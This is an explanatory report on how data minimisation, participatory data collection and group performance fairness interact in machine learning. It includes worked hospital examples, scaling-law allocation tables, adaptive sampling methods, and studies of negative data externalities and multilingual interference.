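# Data minimisation, participatory data collection and group performance fairness in machine learning

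## What do data minimisation, participatory data collection and group performance fairness each ask for?

Machine learning systems learn from past examples to make predictions about new cases. Many of these examples are records about people, such as medical histories, voice recordings, photographs and purchases. Three aims bear on how an organisation should gather and use these records. Data minimisation is the legal and design principle that personal data should be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Participatory data collection means that the people the data describe help decide what to collect, how to collect it and what to use it for. Group performance fairness is the aim of making a model accurate for every relevant group of people, not only on average.

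The three aims have separate origins, and nobody designed them to fit together. Data minimisation is a rule of data protection law. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) traces participatory design to labour movements that wanted workers to have a say in workplace technology. Computer scientists and mathematicians did most of the research on fairness, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) says they paid little attention to law or political philosophy.

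*SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of minimisation techniques, uses the example of a hospital that wants to predict which of its patients will develop a certain disease. The hospital gathers data through paper forms, online surveys and medical devices, and pays a cloud company to train and run the model. Suppose also that the hospital has records on 10,000 patients, with 9,500 from an ethnic majority, group A, and 500 from a minority, group B. A group's allocation is its share of the training set, here 95% for group A and 5% for group B.

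### Data minimisation: enough, and no more

The best-known wording of data minimisation is in Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). It requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose that the organisation has stated.

The word "adequate" may matter most for fairness, though it is easy to overlook. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes it to mean sufficient for the purpose. The ICO warns organisations not to collect data on the off-chance that they will be useful, but also says they may need to collect more than they had planned. The right amount can differ between groups of people who share relevant characteristics. So if a hospital wants to predict disease in all its patients, but its records support good predictions only for group A, it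 arguably holds inadequate data on group B. Applying the guidance this way is an inference, since the ICO's own examples concern clubs, employers and debt collectors rather than training sets.

In *AI system development* (2026), France's regulator, the CNIL, applies data minimisation directly to AI. It permits training on very large volumes of data, provided that developers first work out which personal data they need and collect only those. When several techniques give comparable results, developers should choose the one that uses the least personal data, so deep learning should not be the automatic choice.

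The hospital's records can be treated as a table with a row for each patient and a column for each attribute. Horizontal minimisation means collecting or keeping records about fewer people or events, which leaves fewer rows. Vertical minimisation means collecting or keeping less information about each person. Staab and colleagues list three ways to do it: drop an attribute (suppression), record an age band instead of an exact age (generalisation), or alter the values, for instance by adding random noise (perturbation). Horizontal minimisation protects only the patients whose records are left out, while vertical minimisation gives every patient some protection.

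Noise can come with a formal guarantee. Differential privacy is a guarantee, usually obtained by adding noise, that one person's data can change a computation's output only slightly. An algorithm M satisfies it, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one row, and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ O] + δ.

Small values of ε and δ mean strong protection. But as Staab and colleagues point out, a developer has to collect more data to reach the same accuracy with differential privacy as without it. The hospital may need more patients' records to reveal less about each patient. If it adds the noise only during training, it still holds every record in full. Patients could instead add noise on their own devices before sending anything, though this usually makes the model much less accurate.

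The law treats collecting data and keeping them separately. Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, on storage limitation, lets an organisation keep data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, with exceptions for archiving, research and statistics. The hospital might collect full records and delete them after training its model, or it might collect very little and keep it for years. Deletion can also make fairness harder to assess. CNIL's *Taking data protection into account in data collection and management* (2024) notes that stored training data can make audits possible and some biases easier to measure. It accepts longer storage for these purposes where documentation or summary statistics would not be enough.

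### Participation: from giving data to controlling their use

Suppose the hospital wants recordings of coughs in its training set. Patients could simply supply them. They could also advise on design choices, such as which symptoms to record and what should happen after a high risk score. Or they could control the use of the recordings, with the power to refuse a drug company access or to end the project.

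*Facing the ambiguities of participation in data-driven projects* (Fassbender, Kuehnlein and Henderson, 2025) reviewed 27 projects and distinguished contributing labour and resources from helping to make rules and decisions. A project can have one kind of participation without the other. Citizen science projects often rely on volunteers for data but give them no part in governance, whereas health data collections tend to use existing patient records and, if they involve patients at all, involve them in decisions about access. The patients' role in those decisions varies. Organisers of one biobank interviewed 52 patients and scientists and used the answers to draft a sharing policy. At an acute care data hub in Britain's National Health Service, patients helped write the access procedure. In MIDATA.coop, a health data cooperative, the members decide on requests for access.

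Interviewees in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) considered supplying data a form of participation, although some also resented the feeling that everything they post in public becomes training data. Mushkani's catalogue of 131 participatory AI projects excludes projects whose only evidence of participation was passive data collection. Mushkani's criterion suits this report better, because a patient who hands over a recording and hears no more about it has decided only whether to give it. Supplying data can still lead to a larger role. For example, one pedestrian-mapping project in Fassbender and colleagues' sample planned to gradually hand stewardship of the data to its contributors.

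In practice, the people consulted rarely influence the model itself. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, distinguish four modes of participation, in which designers consult people, include them, collaborate with them, or let them own the process. They then examined 80 research papers that reported participatory methods. Participants could shape the user interface in all 80 projects, but could influence the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds in only eight. In none could they rule out AI as the solution. Mushkani's catalogue looks more encouraging, with participation in governance in 72 of 131 projects and in data collection in 37. But it includes only projects with a documented channel of influence, and Mushkani warns against using its counts to estimate how common such projects are.

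Control over data can also be collective. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes that the people affected by data collection should decide jointly which kinds of data a system may use, in addition to each person's own choice under the GDPR. While a patient's consent covers only that patient's record, a joint decision could keep all psychiatric notes out of the hospital's training set, including those of patients who would have shared them.

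### Fairness: accuracy for every group

Let f be the hospital's model, x the data on a patient, y whether that patient develops the disease, and ℓ a loss function, a number that grows with the size of the error. Rolf, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Striving for data-model efficiency*, define group risk as the model's expected loss on cases from one group g:

R(g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from group g.

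If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, R(g) is the group's error rate. Two common summaries of fairness use the group risks. The gap is the largest R(g) minus the smallest, and worst-group risk is the largest R(g).

What R(g) measures depends on which errors the loss counts. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a cancer that affects fewer than 1% of people. A model that always predicts "no cancer" is over 99% accurate but misses every case. A hospital may therefore care more about recall, the share of true cases that the model detects. If the hospital averages the loss only over patients who develop the cancer, R(g) becomes the share of cases missed.

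Group performance fairness concerns a model's errors, so its aim of equal accuracy differs from demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions. Suppose 20 in every 100 patients in group A and 10 in every 100 in group B will develop a disease, and everyone the model flags gets a place in a monitoring programme. A perfect model has zero group risk for both groups, but it fails demographic parity because it flags 20% of A and 10% of B. To satisfy parity by flagging 15% of each group, the hospital would have to overlook five future patients per hundred people in A and monitor five healthy people per hundred in B. Flagging nobody would also satisfy parity. Parity makes more sense where the decision itself is the benefit to be shared out, as in hiring.

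Now suppose a model misses 10% of cases in group A and 20% in group B. The hospital might catch more of B's cases and bring the 20% down to 14%. Or it might switch to a model that misses 20% in both groups. That would close the gap, but more patients in A would go without a diagnosis and nobody in B would benefit. Narrowing the gap by making results worse for the better-served group and better for nobody is called levelling down. Worst-group risk stays at 20%, which is a good reason to report it beside the gap. A wider gap can also accompany better results for everyone. A model that misses 4% in A and 16% in B is better for both groups than the original model, but its gap is wider.

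Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why standard methods tend to do this. Requiring equal recall doesn't specify how high recall must be, so developers pick the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Accuracy falls least when the method changes predictions for the patients about whom the model is least certain. The method therefore relabels uncertain cases in B as high risk, which finds more disease there, and uncertain cases in A as low risk, which finds less. The relabelling in A brings the two groups' recall rates closer together without helping patients in B.

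A fairness audit, which measures how a system's errors differ between groups, can miss this if it reports only the gap. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) used data from a large US census survey to test a method that sets a separate decision threshold for each group. The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both across the population and for the worst-served subgroup by race and sex. But only 1.7% of the settings that narrowed a gap stayed within one percentage point of the original model's accuracy, so an auditor with a sensible accuracy rule would have rejected nearly all of them.

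*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) links group fairness measures to the "levelling down objection", associated with Derek Parfit, that less inequality is no improvement if it comes only from making the better-off worse off. The objection is stronger in medicine because, as *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) argues, lowering accuracy for any group conflicts with the duties to benefit patients and not to harm them. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that developers can rarely justify levelling down, and recommend that they set minimum rates that every group must reach. A loss to group A is not levelling down if it produces a gain for group B, as happens when the hospital has a fixed number of scans and each one given to a patient in B leaves one fewer for A.

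A mandate for equal accuracy can also harm the disadvantaged group, even when two groups of patients differ only in what it costs to improve the algorithm for them. In the theoretical model of *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), this can happen because the mandate leads doctors who seek payment for using AI, as well as their patients' good, to make worse choices about when to use it.

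### Where the aims conflict

Rolf and colleagues named all three aims together in 2022 and hoped that better training procedures could align them. They based this hope on the finding that more data are not always better. Adding training data from some source can raise one group's expected loss, an effect they describe as a negative data externality. Where that happens, the hospital could use less data and serve the group better.

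Often, though, the problem is too little data on a small group. If the hospital keeps one record in ten, chosen at random, the allocation stays at 95% and 5%, but group B now has only 50 records. If one patient in ten has the disease, the model has about five cases in B to learn from. Vertical minimisation can do similar damage when it targets rare values. Staab and colleagues warn that suppressing records because they are unusual may affect underrepresented groups most.

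Data minimisation also makes group performance harder to measure. To compute R(B), the hospital has to know who belongs to group B, but ethnic origin, like health, religion and sexual orientation, is special category data, which EU law protects most strictly. A hospital that minimises its data by never asking for patients' ethnicity cannot tell whether its model fails the minority. Tomar writes that most institutions that run fairness audits lack complete demographic data.

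Communities with real control may also use it to withhold data. The patients in group B might keep their recordings from companies, exclude whole categories of notes, or decline to take part. Any of these choices can make the model less accurate for them, and the hospital cannot lower R(B) by overruling the patients without taking back the control it gave them.

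## Why can collecting less data widen accuracy gaps between groups?

If the hospital deletes nine in ten records at random, both groups lose the same proportion of their data, but the smaller group usually loses more accuracy. The first few hundred records on a group improve a model's accuracy for that group much more than the last few hundred, so losing thousands of records usually reduces accuracy less for group A than losing a smaller number does for group B.

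Records from A can only partly substitute for records from B. Suppose the risk of a disease rises with age in the same way in both groups but starts from a higher baseline in B. The model can learn the effect of age from every patient, but it can learn B's baseline only from patients in B. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) analyse this case in *Representation Matters*, using a linear model with a shared slope and a separate intercept for each group. The expected squared error for group g is about v(1 + 1/n_g) plus a term that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, where n_g is the number of records from the group and v is the random variation in the outcome. Adding patients from A does not change 1/n_B.

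### A scaling law for each group

Rolf and colleagues propose a more general formula for group risk:

R(g) ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g.

The σ term falls as the number of records from the group grows, and the τ term falls as the total number of records, n, grows. The exponents p and q set how quickly each term falls. The last term, δ_g, is the error that remains however many records are collected. The formula assumes that extra records never make a model worse, which Rolf and colleagues later questioned in 2022.

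A group's own records matter more for some tasks than for others. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets by training models on many subsets of the data. For photographs of animals and vehicles, a group's accuracy depended almost entirely on its own count, with p close to 1/2. For images of skin lesions, younger patients' images barely improved accuracy for patients aged 55 and over, but older patients' images did help younger patients. In the three datasets without images (book reviews, online course records and census data), the total count mattered more. The fitted values were unstable, and the researchers warn against reading them literally.

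A developer might try to make up for missing records by giving the few from B more weight in training. This helped most when a group's share was tiny, but less than a better allocation did. It had little effect on the course and census data, and it increased the error on the book reviews. Giving 50 records extra weight also magnifies anything unusual about them.

### A worked example

In the simplest version of the formula, only a group's own records affect its error and both groups have the same constants, such as error = 0.05 + 1/√n. A hospital has 10,000 patients, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B, and trains its model on all their records. The errors are 6.1% for A and 8.2% for B.

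The hospital then keeps one record in ten, chosen at random. A's error rises to 8.3% and B's to 15%, so the gap grows from 2.1 percentage points to 6.7. Under this formula, dividing both counts by ten always multiplies the gap by √10, or about 3.2.

If the hospital instead keeps 500 records from each group, both groups have an error of 9.5%. Compared with the random cut, B's error is much lower and A's is slightly higher. Average error rises from 9.0% to 9.5% because nine in ten patients belong to A.

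Another allocation beats the random cut on both counts. Rolf and colleagues derive the shares that minimise average error. With equal constants, each group's share should be proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p+1). Here p is 1/2, so B should supply 0.1^(2/3) / (0.1^(2/3) + 0.9^(2/3)), or about 19% of the records. A hospital should therefore over-sample the minority even if it cares only about average error.

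| Choice of records | From A | From B | Error in A | Error in B | Average error | Share of A used | Share of B used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 9,000 | 1,000 | 6.1% | 8.2% | 6.3% | 100% | 100% |
| One in ten at random | 900 | 100 | 8.3% | 15.0% | 9.0% | 10% | 10% |
| Lowest average error | 812 | 188 | 8.5% | 12.3% | 8.9% | 9% | 19% |
| Equal numbers | 500 | 500 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 6% | 50% |

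The hospital could also delete 8,000 records from A and none from B, which would put both groups' errors at 8.2%. In accuracy terms this is levelling down, but it would remove 8,000 patients' records from the training set.

The square root makes the effect in this example fairly large. For the older skin patients, the fitted exponent was only 0.20, so a 90% cut multiplies the part of the error that depends on the group's own records by 1.6 instead of 3.2.

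### What more records cannot fix

The 5% floor in the example would remain however many patients the hospital recruited. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, explain what lies behind such floors by splitting a group's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the attributes on record. Bias is the extra error from a method that cannot represent the right pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Variance is the error that comes from having drawn one training set and not another. The gap between two groups is then

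|(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|,

where N, B and V stand for each group's noise, bias and variance.

More records reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new attributes reduce noise. Horizontal minimisation therefore tends to raise variance, which the hospital can later undo by recruiting more patients. Vertical minimisation can raise noise, which extra patients won't reduce. Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between the groups, their expected errors can be equal only if the model gets more information or accepts more bias or variance than the best predictor would have.

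Chen and colleagues tested the idea on census records of 32,561 people, predicting who earned over $50,000 a year. The model missed high earners at different rates for men and women, and enlarging the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut that gap by 40%. They estimate that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited records. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded attributes may explain pay better for male managers than for female managers. If so, collecting more data about each person, such as finer job categories, would improve fairness more than enlarging the sample.

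A group that makes up a small share of the data doesn't always have a high error. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients, the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who were 3.4% of the sample, while white patients made up 71%.

### Clean data are no guarantee of equal errors

Than (2026) proves three theorems in *No-Free-Fairness* that suggest even a hospital with perfectly accurate records cannot be sure of treating both groups alike. The theorems correspond closely to noise, variance and bias. The most intuitive theorem concerns noise. If the best achievable error for group B is 10%, a model with equal error rates for both groups must have an overall error of at least 10%, however well it could have done on group A. The theorem about bias makes the same point for groups whose pattern the chosen type of model cannot represent.

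The theorem about finite data is the surprising one, because it assumes no noise at all. Its assumptions are:

- The labels are yes or no, and every wrong prediction costs 1.
- Some rule predicts every case correctly.
- The learner sees n records.
- Disparity is the error outside a chosen group divided by the error inside it. A constant c, greater than 0 and at most 1, replaces the error inside the group whenever that error is smaller than c.

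Than proves that for every learning method there is a task of this kind on which the expected ratio is at least 1/4. In the proof, everyone in the chosen group has the label "no". Everyone else belongs to one of at least 2n equally common types, and a coin toss fixes each type's label. The n records can cover at most half of those types. The learner can only guess the labels of the rest and is wrong half the time, so its expected error outside the group is at least 25%. A learner that answers "no" whenever it is unsure would make no mistakes inside the group.

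This result is narrower than the title suggests. Equal errors correspond to a ratio of 1, so a lower bound of 1/4 doesn't rule them out, and a learner could reach parity by doing equally badly on both groups. The proof does show that clean data can leave one group with an error of 25% or more. Than attributes the disparity to small groups being hard to learn, but in the proof the badly served people are everyone outside the chosen group, who may be the majority. Than also argues that strict relative fairness can require exponentially more data, but the same construction keeps overall error high at every sample size, with or without a fairness requirement.

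The types in the proof also have nothing in common with one another, whereas medical prediction depends on the fact that similar patients tend to have similar risks. The proof does not establish how severe these effects are in real applications.

### Who carries the burden of a balanced dataset

In the worked example, equal allocation makes each member of group B nine times as likely as a member of A to be asked for data, because the hospital uses the records of half the patients in B but only one in eighteen in A. Rolf and colleagues warned in 2021 that targeted collection can lead to undue surveillance or bypass consent.

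Whether equal sampling counts as minimisation depends on how data collection is measured, and the words "limited to what is necessary" don't settle which measure to use. Equal and proportional sampling both use 1,000 records, but the highest chance that any patient has of being asked is 50% under equal sampling, compared with 10% under proportional sampling.

The total is a poor measure on its own, since an organisation could lower it while relying more heavily on a few people. But judging only by the burden on each person would favour the random cut, which leaves B with an error of 15%. It seems more sensible to report both figures and ask whether the people who carry the burden also benefit, as group B does here. The 19% allocation is an attractive compromise. It gives B about half the improvement that equal allocation would, and makes its members about twice as likely as A's to be asked.

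These figures are for a hospital that already knows who belongs to B. If it doesn't, it would have to ask roughly 5,000 patients their ethnicity to find 500 members of a group that makes up a tenth of its patients. Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, study how to collect data on a fixed budget when a person's group may be known only after they have been measured. In their example, a researcher has $1,000 to estimate average body mass index in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. A rural clinic has the same share of active adults as the state and charges $2 a measurement, while an urban clinic, where 80% are active, charges $1.

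Spending the whole budget at the rural clinic buys 500 measurements. The best plan buys 424 there and 152 at the urban clinic, then corrects for the surplus of active people. By the researchers' formula, those 576 measurements are as informative as 529 from a perfectly matched sample. This plan makes better use of the money, but it measures 76 more people to gain the statistical value of 29. People could reasonably disagree about which plan is more economical, depending on whether they prioritise getting the most from the budget or limiting data collection.

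### Sampling the worst-served group

To decide in advance how to divide its sample between groups, the hospital needs to know how quickly each group's error falls as more data is collected. Rolf and colleagues tried to forecast this from a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres. The resulting allocations gave a lower worst-group error than equal or proportional sampling, without raising average error. But for a new sample of 40,000 reviews, the estimated ideal share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten different pilots.

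Adaptive sampling avoids the forecast by choosing which group to sample as the data come in. The algorithm in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) starts with two records from each group, one for training and one for testing. In each round, it adds a margin for uncertainty to each group's test error; the margin shrinks as the group's records accumulate. It draws two more records from the group with the highest total and retrains the model. If any group falls below a minimum count, the algorithm samples that group instead. A version without these precautions, which always sampled the group with the highest measured error, often settled on the wrong mix of groups.

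When classifying gender from face photographs, the model was least accurate for Asian people, who made up 14% of the images. Adaptive sampling raised the lowest group accuracy above what equal or unadjusted sampling achieved. It helped less on census data, where the model was least accurate for white men. They already made up 63% of the records, and accuracy for them was limited to about 80.5%. In such a case, the algorithm keeps collecting data from people who gain almost nothing from it, which is hard to reconcile with data minimisation.

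Shekhar and colleagues therefore added a term that favours groups whose accuracy is still improving. In a simulation, this raised accuracy by 4 points for the better-served group and left it about the same for the worst-served group. The method still needs a group label for every record, and it holds back half the records for testing.

Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, object that always collecting from the worst-served group ignores how much each new record helps. In their example of four countries, where a higher score is better, that strategy gives every country 18.8. The allocation with the best average score raises that average to 21.4, but the two worst-served countries get only 17.3. The objection is therefore persuasive only if the average is the goal. Their framework can also help with minimisation,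 because the cost of a record can include a person's time and effort as well as money. A hospital could set a higher cost on records from a group it had already asked for data too often.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) applies active sampling to systems that learn from people's choices between pairs of options. In two studies, active sampling reduced worst-group distortion, where lower is better, from 1.0913 to 1.0795 and from 1.0986 to 1.0695. In the second study, the active method needed only 674 comparisons to do slightly better than the passive method's final result. Active sampling might therefore allow researchers to ask people fewer questions, although the two methods also normalised scores differently. In *FairBED*, Hedman, Alger and colleagues (2026) also build fairness into data collection, but they aim for predictions that don't depend on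 a sensitive attribute rather than for accuracy in the worst-served group.

### When a group does not need its own data

All these methods assume that a badly served group would gain from more of its own data. Newer scaling laws give other groups' data a larger role. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments with languages as the groups. A law based only on the amount of text in the target language explained 70% of the variation in loss, while one that also included text in other languages explained 98%. Training repeatedly on the same Hindi or Swahili text brought diminishing returns, so reusing old records is a limited substitute for collecting new ones.

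In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption. They took models already trained on some data from every group and trained them further on a fixed number of records, varying one group's share from 0 to 100%. On chest X-rays, changing the share of older patients made no difference to accuracy for them. On skin lesions, leaving out the images from one source made the model almost 10% less accurate on that source.

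Neither a group's share of the original data nor its initial accuracy reliably predicted which groups would benefit. The distance between groups in the model's internal representation of the images or text was a better predictor. Where groups overlapped, records from one substituted for records from the other. A hospital with a pre-trained model could measure this distance on a small labelled sample before asking group B for more data. In the X-ray case, a campaign to recruit older patients would have collected their data without improving predictions for them.

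## When does adding data make a model worse for a group?

Recruiting more older X-ray patients would at worst have wasted their data, but in other cases, adding records from one group can make a model worse for another. In 2022, Rolf and colleagues asked when this happens.

### One average for two groups

Suppose the hospital wants to predict a blood measurement with the simplest possible model, which predicts the same number for everybody: the average of its training records. Patients vary around their own group's true average with a variance of 1, and the true average is 0.1 higher in group B than in group A. Even a perfect model would have an expected squared error of 1, so only the excess above 1 matters. For group A, the excess is

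1/(n_A + n_B) + (0.1 × n_B/(n_A + n_B))².

The first term is variance, which shrinks with every record from either group. The second is squared bias, which grows as B's records move the average away from A's true value.

| Records from A | Records from B | Variance | Squared bias | Excess error for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
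| 100 | 900 | 0.0010 | 0.0081 | 0.0091 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.00125 | 0.0025 | 0.00375 |

The more records A has, the less it gains from B's records and the fewer of them it takes to do harm. If A has 50 or fewer, every record added from B helps. If A has 100, the first 100 from B help, but the next 800 undo most of the benefit. If A has 400, the best number to add from B is about 57, adding more than 133 is worse than adding none, and adding 400 raises A's excess error by half.

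*Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) works out the same trade-off for hospitals that average their models instead of exchanging patient records. In its example, individual noise has a variance of 10 and the hospitals' true means have a variance of 1. If three hospitals have 5 patients each, averaging models cuts each one's expected error from 2 to 1.3. If they have 25 patients each, it doubles the error from 0.4 to 0.8. The break-even point is 10 patients each, which is the ratio of the two variances.

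### The definition, and the room for improvement

The definition that Rolf and colleagues give starts from a fixed training procedure, meaning a type of model and the loss it minimises in training. Let n list how many records come from each source, and let E[R(g); n] be the expected risk for group g when the training set is a random draw of those sizes. A negative data externality exists if, for some group g, there is a smaller list n′, with n′_h ≤ n_h for every source h, such that

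E[R(g); n′] < E[R(g); n].

The comparison is with any smaller dataset, and not only with one that leaves the other group out. The case with 900 records from B therefore counts as an externality, even though A does better there than with no records from B at all. The size of the externality for group g is the largest reduction in risk that a smaller dataset could bring:

Δ_g = max over n′ ≤ n of (E[R(g); n] − E[R(g); n′]).

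With 100 records from A and 900 from B, the best smaller dataset for A has 100 records from each group, so Δ_A is 0.0091 − 0.0075 = 0.0016.

Rolf and colleagues prove that the hospital could use the data it already has to lower expected risk for g by at least Δ_g, without raising it for any group that doesn't overlap with g. In their proof, the hospital finds the sample sizes n′ that are best for g, draws that many records at random from each source and trains a second model on them. It uses the second model for patients in g and the original model for everyone else. Unlike levelling down, this lowers expected risk for g by Δ_g without changing anyone else's predictions.

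Δ_g is only a lower bound because a more sophisticated method may do better. In the example, the hospital could predict for A with a weighted average, 53% from A's own mean and 47% from B's. This uses all 1,000 records and lowers A's excess error by 0.0038, to 0.0053, but choosing the weights requires a good estimate of how far apart the two groups are.

The split model works only if the hospital knows each patient's group when it makes a prediction, and Rolf and colleagues consider the method computationally reasonable only for a small number of groups. The guarantee also fails when groups overlap. A second model for women would change the predictions for Muslim women, which might raise the risk for Muslims. The hospital also has to estimate Δ_g from trial runs, and it will tend to overestimate the gain if it tries many subsets and picks the one with the best score.

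### Two causes, two remedies

Rolf and colleagues simulate one cause, a model too simple to fit both groups. In both groups, the outcome falls by 1 for each unit increase in a measured attribute, but the intercept is −10 in group A and +10 in group B. The groups also have different typical values of the attribute. A single line fitted to both groups is too steep, and the harm to one group keeps growing as records from the other are added. Letting the model fit a separate intercept for each group, with a shared slope, removes the harm at every sample size.

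The other cause is noise. Here both groups follow the same line, but B's records scatter more widely around it and cover a narrower range of the attribute, so each one gives less information about the slope. Adding a small or moderate number of B's records makes the model worse for A, but adding a very large number does no harm and can help.

The shared average shows the same pattern if both groups have the same true mean but B's noise variance is 10. Starting from 100 records from A, adding 100 from B raises A's excess error from 0.0100 to 0.0275, while adding 900 instead lowers it to 0.0091. Separate models would prevent the harm, but A would no longer benefit when B has many records. Rolf and colleagues recommend reweighting instead. If each record from B counts one tenth as much as a record from A, adding the 900 records lowers A's excess error to 0.0053.

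With 900 records from B, A's excess error is 0.0091 under either cause, so the hospital can't tell from a single measurement which remedy to use. Collecting still more from B would distinguish the causes, since the error would climb back towards 0.0100 if the groups' averages differ and fall towards zero if B's records are merely noisy. But that takes a lot of extra data just to identify the cause, which is hard to reconcile with data minimisation.

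### Book reviews and toxic comments

To find out whether externalities occur in real data, Rolf and colleagues first used Goodreads book reviews, half of history and biography and half of fantasy and paranormal fiction. They trained a linear model to predict from the words of a review whether the reader had given the book five stars. They fixed the number of reviews from one genre and added random reviews from the other, up to a full training set of 400,000, and repeated each run ten times. They scored the model by the probability that it ranked a random five-star review above a random lower-rated one.

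Adding reviews from the other genre tended to lower a genre's score only once that genre had enough reviews of its own, as expected from the shared average, and the losses were small. In some runs, adding a moderate number of reviews from the other genre gave the best result, so neither complete pooling nor complete separation was always best. Still, two models trained on different subsets would have served both genres better than one model trained on everything.

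The second experiment used CivilComments, a collection of online comments that annotators had labelled as toxic or not. The training set had 405,130 comments, and the groups were comments about women (53,429), men (44,848), Christians (40,423) and Muslims (21,006). The researchers used small versions of the language model BERT that varied in width and number of layers. They trained each version on all the comments about one group and then added random comments from the rest of the training set.

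Model simplicity does not seem to be the only cause of externalities. Larger models sometimes reduced the harm, but for comments about women and about Muslims, adding layers could make it worse, even though deeper models tended to score higher overall.

The training schedule makes this result hard to interpret. Every run had 50,000 steps of 64 comments each, so adding data also reduced how many times the model trained on each of the group's own comments. A model trained only on the comments about Muslims went through them about 150 times, whereas a model trained on the full set went through them about 8 times. The researchers also used the same settings for every model size, which may not have suited the larger models.

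### Borrowing records from other hospitals

An organisation that has used all its own records usually has to get more from elsewhere. *When More is Less* (2023) reports that adding an outside dataset lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of tasks. When the researchers kept the total number of records constant, the figure rose to 51%, which suggests that the extra volume had offset some of the harm. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found that pooling intensive care records across hospitals could reduce both overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served group. They attribute this to a trade-off between the benefit of a larger sample and the harm of training on patients who differ from those the model will serve.

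Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, measured these effects by ethnicity in 12 US hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 records from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. On average across the hospitals, adding the best source raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points, and adding the worst lowered it by 4.1. At one hospital, adding records from any other hospital improved accuracy for Black and white patients but reduced it for patients in the "other" category. Some of this variation is probably chance, because a test set of 400 includes only about 20 Black patients at a hospital where they make up 5% of patients.

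A hospital would like to choose a source before it asks for the records. Tan and colleagues tried choosing the source with the most patients from the target group, the one with the highest proportion of them, and the one whose patients most resembled the hospital's own. None of these rules reliably predicted which additions would help.

The best guide was the difference between the proportion of a group that the model flagged and the proportion that had the outcome. Additions that reduced this difference tended to raise accuracy for minority patients. The relationship is partly arithmetic, because the difference cannot exceed the error rate. To calculate the difference, the hospital needs the other hospital's records, a model trained on them, and outcomes broken down by ethnicity.

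### Languages that compete for one model

The largest recent experiments on interference involve languages rather than patients. Adding languages to a model can make it worse at the ones it already covers, an effect researchers call the curse of multilinguality. They disagree about how serious it is, partly because their experiments hold different things constant.

Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, trained small models on every pair of 83 languages and compared them with models trained on one language. Adding a second language made the model worse in every case but one, in which Bosnian gained slightly from Croatian. But all the models trained for the same number of steps, so each language in a pair received about half as much training, and the result overstates the harm that the second language itself does.

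Longpre and colleagues used a stricter test. They trained a model on equal amounts of two languages and measured how much text it needed to match a model trained on the target language alone. If it needed more than twice as much text in total, it had read more of the target language than the single-language model without doing better, so the other language must have interfered. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, while Urdu and Pashto did badly when paired with any other language in the comparison. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted the effect in the other direction. Languages that shared a script interfered with each other less, which Alastruey and colleagues also found.

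*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) reports the most reassuring results. When the researchers fixed the total amount of text, raising English to half or more of it made the model worse at the other 29 languages. Adding English while keeping the text in those languages constant did almost no harm, even with English at 60%. They also increased the number of languages from 25 to 400 while keeping the amount of English fixed. The loss on English did not change when rare languages kept their natural, very small shares, and rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707, when rare languages were given extra weight. The researchers attribute the remaining harm to limited model capacity and noisy text in rare languages, which are close to the two causes in the 2022 simulations.

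More data did not prevent the problem in every task. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested models that turn informal spelling into standard spelling. Performance fell by about 40% with twelve languages in one model, even though each added language increased the total amount of data. It fell by about 52% when the researchers capped the total.

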